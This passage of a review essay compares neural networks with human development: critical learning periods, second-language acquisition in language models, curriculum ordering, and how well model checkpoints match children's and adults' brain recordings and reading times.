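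The critical period appeared even when the learning rate, the size of each weight adjustment, was held constant. The common practice of lowering that rate late in training therefore cannot fully explain the loss of plasticity. Achille and colleagues attribute it to how the network distributes information among its layers. They measured Fisher information, which reflects how strongly a network's predictions depend on its weights. Fisher information rose steeply early in training and later fell, and networks were most sensitive to blur when it was high. After this phase, a network that had trained on blurred images could no longer shift its reliance from the top layer to the lower ones.

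A related effect occurs when a network has two inputs, like two eyes. In *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022), early blur in one input left the network with units that responded only to the other input. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) reports that competition between inputs produces critical periods even in networks that only multiply and add. In both studies, the impairment was greater in deeper networks.

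Saxe and colleagues' equations for deep linear networks help to explain why. Suppose that two pathways can carry the same pattern, which has strength 1, and that u and v are the amounts each carries. With two layers in each pathway,

τ du/dt = 2u(1 − u − v)  and  τ dv/dt = 2v(1 − u − v)

where τ is a time constant. Each pathway grows in proportion to its size, so once both are open, the ratio between them never changes. If both start at 0.001 and the second stays blocked until the first reaches 0.1, the first ends up carrying 99% of the pattern and the second 1%. In a one-layer network, both would grow at the same rate whatever their size, and they would end at about 55% and 45%. Depth turns a brief early disadvantage into a permanent one.

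### Learning a second language late

People who start a second language after childhood usually learn its grammar less well than those who start early. Adults who stop using their first language mostly keep it, while young children can lose theirs. In *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* (2024), Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues tested whether language models show either pattern.

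They trained GPT-2 and RoBERTa models on pairs of languages, mainly English with German or Finnish, using 600 million tokens of each. In one condition, they reduced plasticity after the first language with a method called elastic weight consolidation, which changes the loss to

L = L₂ + λR

Here L₂ is the ordinary loss on the second language, and R grows as the weights that mattered most for the first language move away from their old values. A larger λ makes those weights harder to change.

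| Training | Second language | First language |
|---|---|---|
| Both languages from the start | Slightly worse than, or about equal to, learning it second | Kept |
| One language, then the other | Learned well | Almost completely lost |
| One language, then both | Better than the row above in RoBERTa, worse in GPT-2 | Kept |
| One language, then the other with reduced plasticity | Learned much less well | Partly kept |

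Ordinary models therefore showed neither human pattern. Starting the second language late did no harm, and the models lost the first language once they stopped training on it. Training for 48 passes on each language instead of six did not help them retain the first.

This refutes the strong claim that any successful statistical learner will develop a critical period. It is only weak evidence that the human critical period is innate, as Constantinescu and colleagues acknowledge, because models differ from people in many other ways. Reducing plasticity did produce both effects, but when λ was high enough to keep the first language at its original level, the models learned almost nothing of the second. Adults who move abroad, by contrast, can usually keep one language and still learn a good deal of another.

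The contrast with image networks may arise because blur removes information that the network will need, whereas learning German teaches a model much that is useful for English. Text also leaves out the sounds of language, where late learners' difficulties are especially obvious. *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?* (2025) makes this objection to earlier work with text, because infants first encounter language as speech.

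### Traces of a forgotten language

*Lost but not erased* (Plantinga, Moore and colleagues, 2026) studied speech using a model of international adoption. Adults adopted from Korea who grew up in Sweden or the Netherlands relearn Korean sound contrasts faster than people who never heard the language, even if they remember no Korean.

The researchers trained speech recognition models on one language and then switched abruptly to another. They kept the learning rate constant after an initial warm-up, so the training schedule did not make the models less plastic. Models that switched from German to French soon performed no better on German than when the audio was scrambled. They became about as accurate in French as models trained only on French (93.6% against 93.7%).

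When the models trained on German again, they reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than models that had never heard it. They also needed 12.8% fewer steps than models that had switched from English to French, so most of the advantage came from the earlier training on German specifically rather than from earlier training on just any language. Swapping the lowest layers with those of a French-only model reduced the advantage more than swapping higher layers did. This fits Achille and colleagues' finding that early experience has its most lasting effects on low-level processing.

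Plantinga and colleagues argue that experience should be the null hypothesis, so anyone who attributes such an effect to maturation should show that it exceeds what learning alone produces. That is reasonable for lasting traces of a first language. But the study did not reproduce the difficulty of learning a language late, which is also part of the human critical period. Models trained on German first reached 80% accuracy in French in 30% fewer French steps than models that began with French. The models also learned from recordings paired with transcripts, which infants don't have.

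### Sorting the text

Parents' speech to children becomes more complex as the children grow, so researchers have tried presenting text to models in a similar order. Many of these attempts come from the BabyLM challenge, a competition that began in 2023 to train good models on at most 10 million or 100 million words. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports that entrants sorted text by sentence length, variety of vocabulary or grammatical complexity, with no consistent benefit. Ordering examples by their measured effect on the model made a substantial difference, but parents could not use this method with children.

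In 2024, Steven Feng, Noah Goodman and Michael Frank trained language models on 29 million words of child-directed speech. They found that ordering the conversations by the child's age made little difference, but keeping the utterances within each conversation in order did matter.

Two studies from 2026 changed the order at a larger scale. *ZGCM-1* (2026) trained a model with 7 billion parameters. It sorted the general text in the first trillion tokens of pretraining from simple to complex vocabulary and mixed in code and mathematics separately. In a trial, the new schedule lowered the loss, measured in bits per byte, from 0.97 to 0.94 on mathematics and from 1.99 to 0.81 on code. The code tests did not match, so only the direction of that result is reliable. On general benchmarks, the loss rose by 0.03 to 0.09. The model therefore became slightly worse at the kind of text that had been sorted,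 which is poor support for starting small.

In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) first trained a model with 254 million parameters on 2.5 billion tokens of formal logic, which no infant encounters. The model had to predict the next step of a derivation, such as "Q" from "P implies Q" and "P". They then discarded everything tied to the logical symbols, kept the rest of the network, and trained it on about 100 billion tokens of ordinary text.

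On 17 simple language tasks from *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, this model reached an average of 80% with 36 billion fewer tokens of text than a model without the logic training. Its final average was 87.4%, compared with 77.3% for the other model. Their scores on BLiMP hardly differed. Starting with nested brackets gave a smaller gain on the 17 tasks, to 80.3%, and starting with procedures such as sorting gave no gain.

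These results come from a single full run of each model. The choice of tasks also favoured the early training, because Cheng and colleagues kept only tasks on which at least one model given it had reached 80%. But Constantinescu and colleagues found a similar effect. Starting with the programming language Java helped models with English grammar more than starting with most human languages did.

The order of training can therefore change how fast a model learns, but the most effective orders differ from the order in which children learn. Children speak fluently years before they can follow a formal proof. As with the correlation between models' mathematical skills and the school curriculum, an order that suits a model does not necessarily suit a child, or vice versa.

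### Does realistic input make a model childlike?

In a September 2026 review, Bazin and colleagues question whether studying BabyLM models reveals much about how children learn grammar. The best model they consider scored 81% on BLiMP after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million, compared with nearly 90% for individual adults. On constructions that feature in debates about innate grammar, a GPT-2 model trained on 10 million words scored 65%. They conclude that results from these models have not refuted the argument that children need innate knowledge of grammar. They add, correctly, that the models' failures do not prove that argument either.

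Bazin and colleagues also make a strong criticism of training methods. A child hears each conversation once, but most of the models they reviewed made 3 to 10 passes through their data. Thamma and Heilbron's models made about 200 passes through the smaller dataset. The organisers of BabyLM have defended repetition by arguing that people can revisit their memories, but Bazin and colleagues reply that this argument makes a large, unsupported assumption about how children learn.

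In their most ambitious argument, Bazin and colleagues infer that models and children must learn by different computations, because replacing child-directed speech with Wikipedia has no consistent effect on models' grammar scores. The result does not easily support that inference. BLiMP mostly tests grammar that occurs in all kinds of English, so the source of the text may matter little to any learner. Bazin and colleagues also cite research on the Tsimane people of Bolivia, whose children hear very little speech addressed to them. If those children learn their language normally, the lack of a consistent effect in models does not clearly distinguish them from children.

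The comparison also combines studies with different architectures and focuses on the highest-scoring models. One winner in 2025 had trained on no child-directed speech. The model with the best grammar scores does not necessarily learn most like a child, and final scores do not show the order in which it learned.

### When researchers build maturation in

If a model resembles children only after researchers give it a growing memory or less flexible weights, this weakens the claim that ordinary training resembles development, because the ordinary model, which serves as the control, lacks the childlike pattern. The experiment instead supports the claim that maturation could be enough to produce the pattern in children.

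How much support it gives depends on where the added constraint came from. Cotterell (2026) argues in *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* that someone can construct a language model to fit almost any pattern of reading difficulty. Such a model explains the pattern only if there are independent reasons for its design, such as measurements of human memory. Brainerd made a similar complaint about Piaget's stages.

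By this standard, growing memory is the best-motivated of these additions, because Mita and colleagues based its growth on studies of children's working memory. Thamma and Heilbron's buffer also has a basis in human memory, although they added it after simple fading had failed. The penalty in the second-language study is the weakest case, because Constantinescu and colleagues used it to prevent forgetting and set its strength so that the models ended up equally good at both languages.

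Parallels that appear without such additions, like the faster relearning of German, are better evidence about ordinary training. But they concern the lasting effects of early experience, and none of these experiments tested whether maturation brings the order of learning closer to children's. In earlier work, limiting GPT-2's size or context did not make its language childlike, though those limits stayed fixed during training. A good test for a model with growing memory would be whether its word learning accelerates as children's does, because improving memory is one suspected cause of that acceleration.

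## Partly trained models compared with brains and readers

Researchers can also compare models with people without testing either on words or grammar. They record brain activity or eye movements while people read or hear a text, give a model the same text, and measure how well the model's internal activity or surprisal predicts the recordings. If training followed the course of human development, early checkpoints should best match young children and later ones should best match adults.

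### Listening to "The Little Prince"

The study most often cited for such a match is *Emergence of Language in the Developing Brain* (Evanson, Bulteau and colleagues, 2025), from Meta, a Paris hospital and two French universities. Its lead author also led the comparison of GPT-2 with Hebrew-speaking children. The study recorded brain activity in 46 participants aged 2 to 46 as they listened to a French audiobook of "The Little Prince", for 40 minutes on average. All the participants had severe epilepsy, and doctors had placed electrodes inside their brains as part of their treatment, more than 7,400 in total. One person had electrodes implanted on two occasions and counts as two participants.

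The researchers used two methods, encoding and decoding. In encoding, a linear model predicts the signal at each electrode from features of the speech, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual signals in parts of the recording not used to fit the model. Decoding predicts the features from brain activity. The features were 12 properties of speech sounds, such as whether a sound is nasal, and two properties of words (how common a word is and its part of speech).

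| Brain area | Ages 2–5 | Ages 6–11 | Ages 12 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superior temporal gyrus, which processes speech sounds | 0.053 | 0.129 | 0.116 |
| Superior temporal sulcus, just below it | 0.040 | 0.091 | 0.080 |
| Visual areas, for comparison (not significant) | 0.008 | 0.010 | 0.011 |

Sound properties were about equally easy to decode at all ages, but word properties were harder to decode in the youngest group than in the two older groups, which did not differ from each other. In the youngest children, the researchers found clear language information in the superior temporal gyrus but none in the frontal, parietal and anterior temporal areas that also handle language in adults.

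The paper charts the participants aged two to five but doesn't state how many there were. The statistics imply at least ten, because the test used can't produce a p-value as low as the reported 0.001 with fewer. Ten is a large sample for recordings inside the brain but a small one for a claim about development. The study also compares different people instead of following the same children as they grow, and it includes nobody under two, because surgeons rarely implant electrodes in children whose skulls are still soft. Evanson and colleagues acknowledge that children with severe epilepsy may not represent healthy development. A two-year-old also may not follow "The Little Prince", the book used in the study, and a child who has stopped paying attention will probably show weaker responses to its words.

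### Before and after training

Evanson and colleagues then replaced the hand-picked features with the internal activity of wav2vec 2.0, a model that learns from recorded speech, and Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. They tested each model with random weights and again after full training.

The comparison with development relies on the results for Llama, whose activity was easier to decode from the brains of the two older groups than from those of the youngest. The gain in decoding score from the untrained to the trained model was also larger in the older groups. For wav2vec 2.0, the decoding scores did not clearly vary with age. According to the paper's abstract, training gave the models representations that "can only be identified in the adult human brain".

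That claim is too strong, even on the paper's own results. The 6-to-11-year-olds did not differ from the oldest group, so "adult" should at least be "school-age". On the encoding measure, training improved the model's match in every age group, including the youngest. The evidence that training helped more in some groups than in others is also statistically fragile. The one-tailed p-values were 0.02 for the middle group and 0.04 for the oldest, and a two-tailed test would roughly double them.

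A more basic problem is that word frequency and part of speech, which involve no training, showed the same age pattern as Llama. Older brains carried more decodable information about words, so any source of such information, whether a dictionary or a trained network, should match them better than it matches younger brains. The result is evidence about how children's brains develop, but it reveals very little about how a model changes during training.

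### The claim of recapitulation

*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) goes further, stating that the brain's development appears to be "spontaneously recapitulated by LLMs during their training". It attributes this to an "analysis of model checkpoints", but the only study it cites for this, by Evanson and colleagues, used no checkpoints between the random weights and the finished model. Comparing those two points can show that training made a difference, but not that the model passed through the same intermediate states as a child, or in the same order.

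The trained models predicted the youngest children's brain activity better than the untrained ones did. The Decoder's *How 'The Little Prince' and AI help us better understand language development* therefore also stretches the result when it says that toddlers' brains "resemble the early, untrained state of an AI model". An untrained model has learned no words, while most two-year-olds say dozens or hundreds. In Neuroscience News' *Using AI to Map a Child's Path to Language Mastery*, Jean-Rémi King, one of the study's senior researchers, is more careful, acknowledging that the underlying mechanisms "remain to be uncovered".

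Kendiukhov also counts a 2024 study by Jiří Milička and colleagues as evidence of a parallel. They prompted fully trained models to speak as children of various ages. The models' language became more complex as the pretended age rose, with a spurt between one and two. Each model's weights were the same at every pretended age, so the result shows what the models had learned about how children talk, not what they were like earlier in training. Researchers who looked at real early checkpoints found that the output did not resemble a younger child's speech.

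Some evidence also suggests that more skilled children don't always match a trained model better. In *Contextual language representations link narrative processing to language and literacy in children*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) scanned Cantonese-speaking children aged about 8 to 13 while they listened to a story, and predicted the scans from a fully trained model with a billion parameters. Among the 16 children who took a full set of language tests, the model predicted brain activity less well in those with higher literacy scores. The scores were adjusted for age, the sample was tiny, and seven of the 16 had a learning disorder, so this hardly refutes the Little Prince study. But the result makes it harder to treat a model's fit to a child's brain as a measure of the child's maturity.

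### Checkpoints and adult brains

Several studies have compared checkpoints saved during training with brain scans, but the scans were of adults. The clearest result concerns the left side of the brain, which is dominant for language in most people. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier, 2026) compared ten checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, taken after between 1 billion and about 4 trillion tokens of training, with scans of 49 English speakers listening to the same book.

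At first OLMo-2 predicted activity in both brain hemispheres about equally well. At around 10 billion tokens, it became noticeably better at predicting the left hemisphere than the right. At the same point, its scores on grammatical minimal pairs rose and it began to write well-formed sentences. Its scores on arithmetic, science questions and common sense followed different curves. The same pattern appeared in two Pythia models and with French and Chinese listeners. In French and Chinese, which make up little of OLMo-2's training text, both the grammatical ability and the left-hemisphere advantage appeared later. This shared delay makes it much less likely that their timing matched by coincidence.

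The change in this experiment was in how much of the listeners' brain activity the model could predict, not in the brains themselves. Ola Ozernov-Palchik and colleagues reported that children's language network is already as lopsided between the hemispheres as an adult's by age four, so the model's transition has no obvious counterpart in the brain at the age when children are mastering grammar.

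Other measures of fit to the brain change differently during training. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *From Language to Cognition*, found that models' overall fit to brain activity began to improve before their grammar did, and that knowledge and reasoning came later still. Nakagi, Tada and colleagues (2025), in *Triple Phase Transitions*, report that fit to the whole brain rose, fell while the models' performance on tasks stagnated, and then rose again, so the models did not steadily become more like the adult brain on this measure.

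*Training-Driven Representational Geometry Modularization Predicts Brain Alignment in Language Models* (2026) reports the closest parallel to the children's sequence, in which temporal areas come before frontal ones. In Pythia models, some layers predict brain activity better than others, and this difference settled early for temporal areas and more gradually for frontal ones. The resemblance is suggestive, but a difference between layers is not the same as the appearance of word information in a child's frontal lobe. The evidence is further along for vision. Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier describe a 2025 study by Josephine Raugel and colleagues in which an image model matched early sensory areas first and needed more training to match higher ones. Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier leave the equivalent study of language to future work.

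### How well surprisal predicts reading times

Reading times provide another comparison with adults, and a more precise one. People tend to spend longer on words that are harder to predict, so a model whose expectations resemble a reader's should have high surprisal where the reader slows down. Long and rare words also take longer to read, whatever the context. Researchers therefore fit two regressions to the reading times, one with only baseline properties such as length and frequency, and one that also includes the model's surprisal. The measure of fit is the gain in log likelihood:

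ΔLL = LL(baseline + surprisal) − LL(baseline)

A gain of 0.01 per word, using natural logarithms, means that adding surprisal makes each observed reading time about 1% more probable on average.

Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler found in 2023 that this gain rises until Pythia models have trained on about 2 billion tokens, less than 1% of the full run. It then falls, although the models keep getting better at predicting text. Rare words seem to be part of the reason. Suppose readers slow down at "Westphalia" in "the Treaty of Westphalia". An early checkpoint might give the name a surprisal of 14 bits, which fits the delay. By the end of training, the phrase has appeared in the training data so often that the surprisal might be 1 bit, which would not help explain the delay.

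Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, propose that the peak in fit depends on when specialised attention heads form, which in Pythia is at about 2 billion tokens, rather than on the token count itself. To separate the two explanations, they trained small GPT-2 models with different batch sizes, so that the heads formed after very different amounts of text. The peak moved with the formation of the heads, across three orders of magnitude, which a fixed threshold of 2 billion tokens cannot explain.

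The pattern held in three of four collections of reading times, but not in MECO, an eye-tracking collection. Aoyama and Wilcox point to known errors in MECO's data, such as words misaligned by one position, but they used a corrected version, so the exception may be real.

They then tried to show that the heads cause the decline, first by disabling one head at a time and checking whether the fit improved. In the smallest Pythia model they tested, at 2 billion tokens, removing a head improved the fit to one collection more when the head behaved more like an induction head (a correlation of 0.7). In the GPT-2 models, the relationship was mostly the reverse. Of 200 such correlations, more than half were not significant, and none remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

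Next, they trained two-layer GPT-2 models with penalties for forming the heads. Penalising attention between grammatically related words, as Chen and colleagues had done with BERT, generally improved the models' fit at the end of training. On one collection, the fit kept improving instead of declining as it normally would. Penalising the copying behaviour of induction heads had mixed effects, and neither penalty removed the decline in every case.

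These results suggest that the transition changes what the model learns afterwards, which is how Aoyama and Wilcox interpret them. However, the penalties also made the models worse at grammar or in-context learning, and weaker models often fit reading times better, so the models' weakness could explain the results instead. Comparing penalised and ordinary models at the same loss would help to rule this out.

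### Readers and short word sequences

A simpler explanation is that readers' eyes respond mostly to short sequences of words. Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, first calculated surprisal without neural networks, using word counts from six large bodies of text, and compared it with the eye movements of 470 people reading short passages. Surprisal from single words and pairs correlated best with reading times, and the correlation was weaker for each longer sequence length.

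They then measured how closely each Pythia checkpoint's surprisal matched that of a 2-gram model and the time readers first spent on each word. Across checkpoints, these two measures correlated at 0.99. The relationship also held for two other families of models and for people reading a whole novel. Two curves that peak at the same step tend to correlate highly, so the result from simple counts is the more independent evidence.

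The timing of eye movements makes the idea plausible. Readers usually spend less than 250 milliseconds on a word before moving on, and the brain needs at least 110 milliseconds of that time to prepare the movement. Readers therefore often decide to move on before they have fully worked out how the previous word fits into the sentence. Knowing which word it was may be enough to form a rough expectation of the next one.

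This explanation also accounts for a result in the other study that induction heads cannot explain. Aoyama and Wilcox found that the decline also began in one-layer models, which cannot form induction heads, but not in models with no attention layers, which can learn little more than which word follows which. If readers rely on short sequences, any model that learns to use more distant words should start to become less like them. Specialised heads would then be one way this happens, so the two explanations are compatible.

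### Closest to adults, but in one respect

In these reading studies, a model's fit to people's reading times peaks very early in training and then declines for most of the run. The readers were adults, so if further training resembled a child's development into an adult, the fit should keep rising.

The peak shows only that the model's word-by-word predictions are about as shallow as those that guide a reader's eyes. The model is not adult-like in other ways at that point. At 2 billion tokens, the models in Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier's study had not yet made their main improvement in grammar, while adult readers already know the grammar of their language. This counts against one possible defense of the parallel, that the model passes through an adult-like state and then overshoots because it is trained on far more text than any person reads.

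Later checkpoints better match other measures of adult processing. Michaelov and Levy note that stronger models better predict the N400, an electrical response in the brain about 300 to 500 milliseconds after a word appears. The difference between the hemispheres also continued to grow slightly after 10 billion tokens. So no single checkpoint is closest to a mature human on every measure, and "more humanlike" means little unless researchers specify the human measurement.

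A proper test of recapitulation would need to compare checkpoints with children. Researchers could give the same easy stories to six-year-olds, ten-year-olds and adults, record their brain activity or eye movements, and find which checkpoint fits each group best. Younger children's recordings are noisier, which lowers the fit at every checkpoint but should not consistently change which one fits best. If the best-fitting checkpoint came later for older groups, even after allowing for the children's reading fluency and comprehension, that would be the first direct evidence that training and development run in the same direction.
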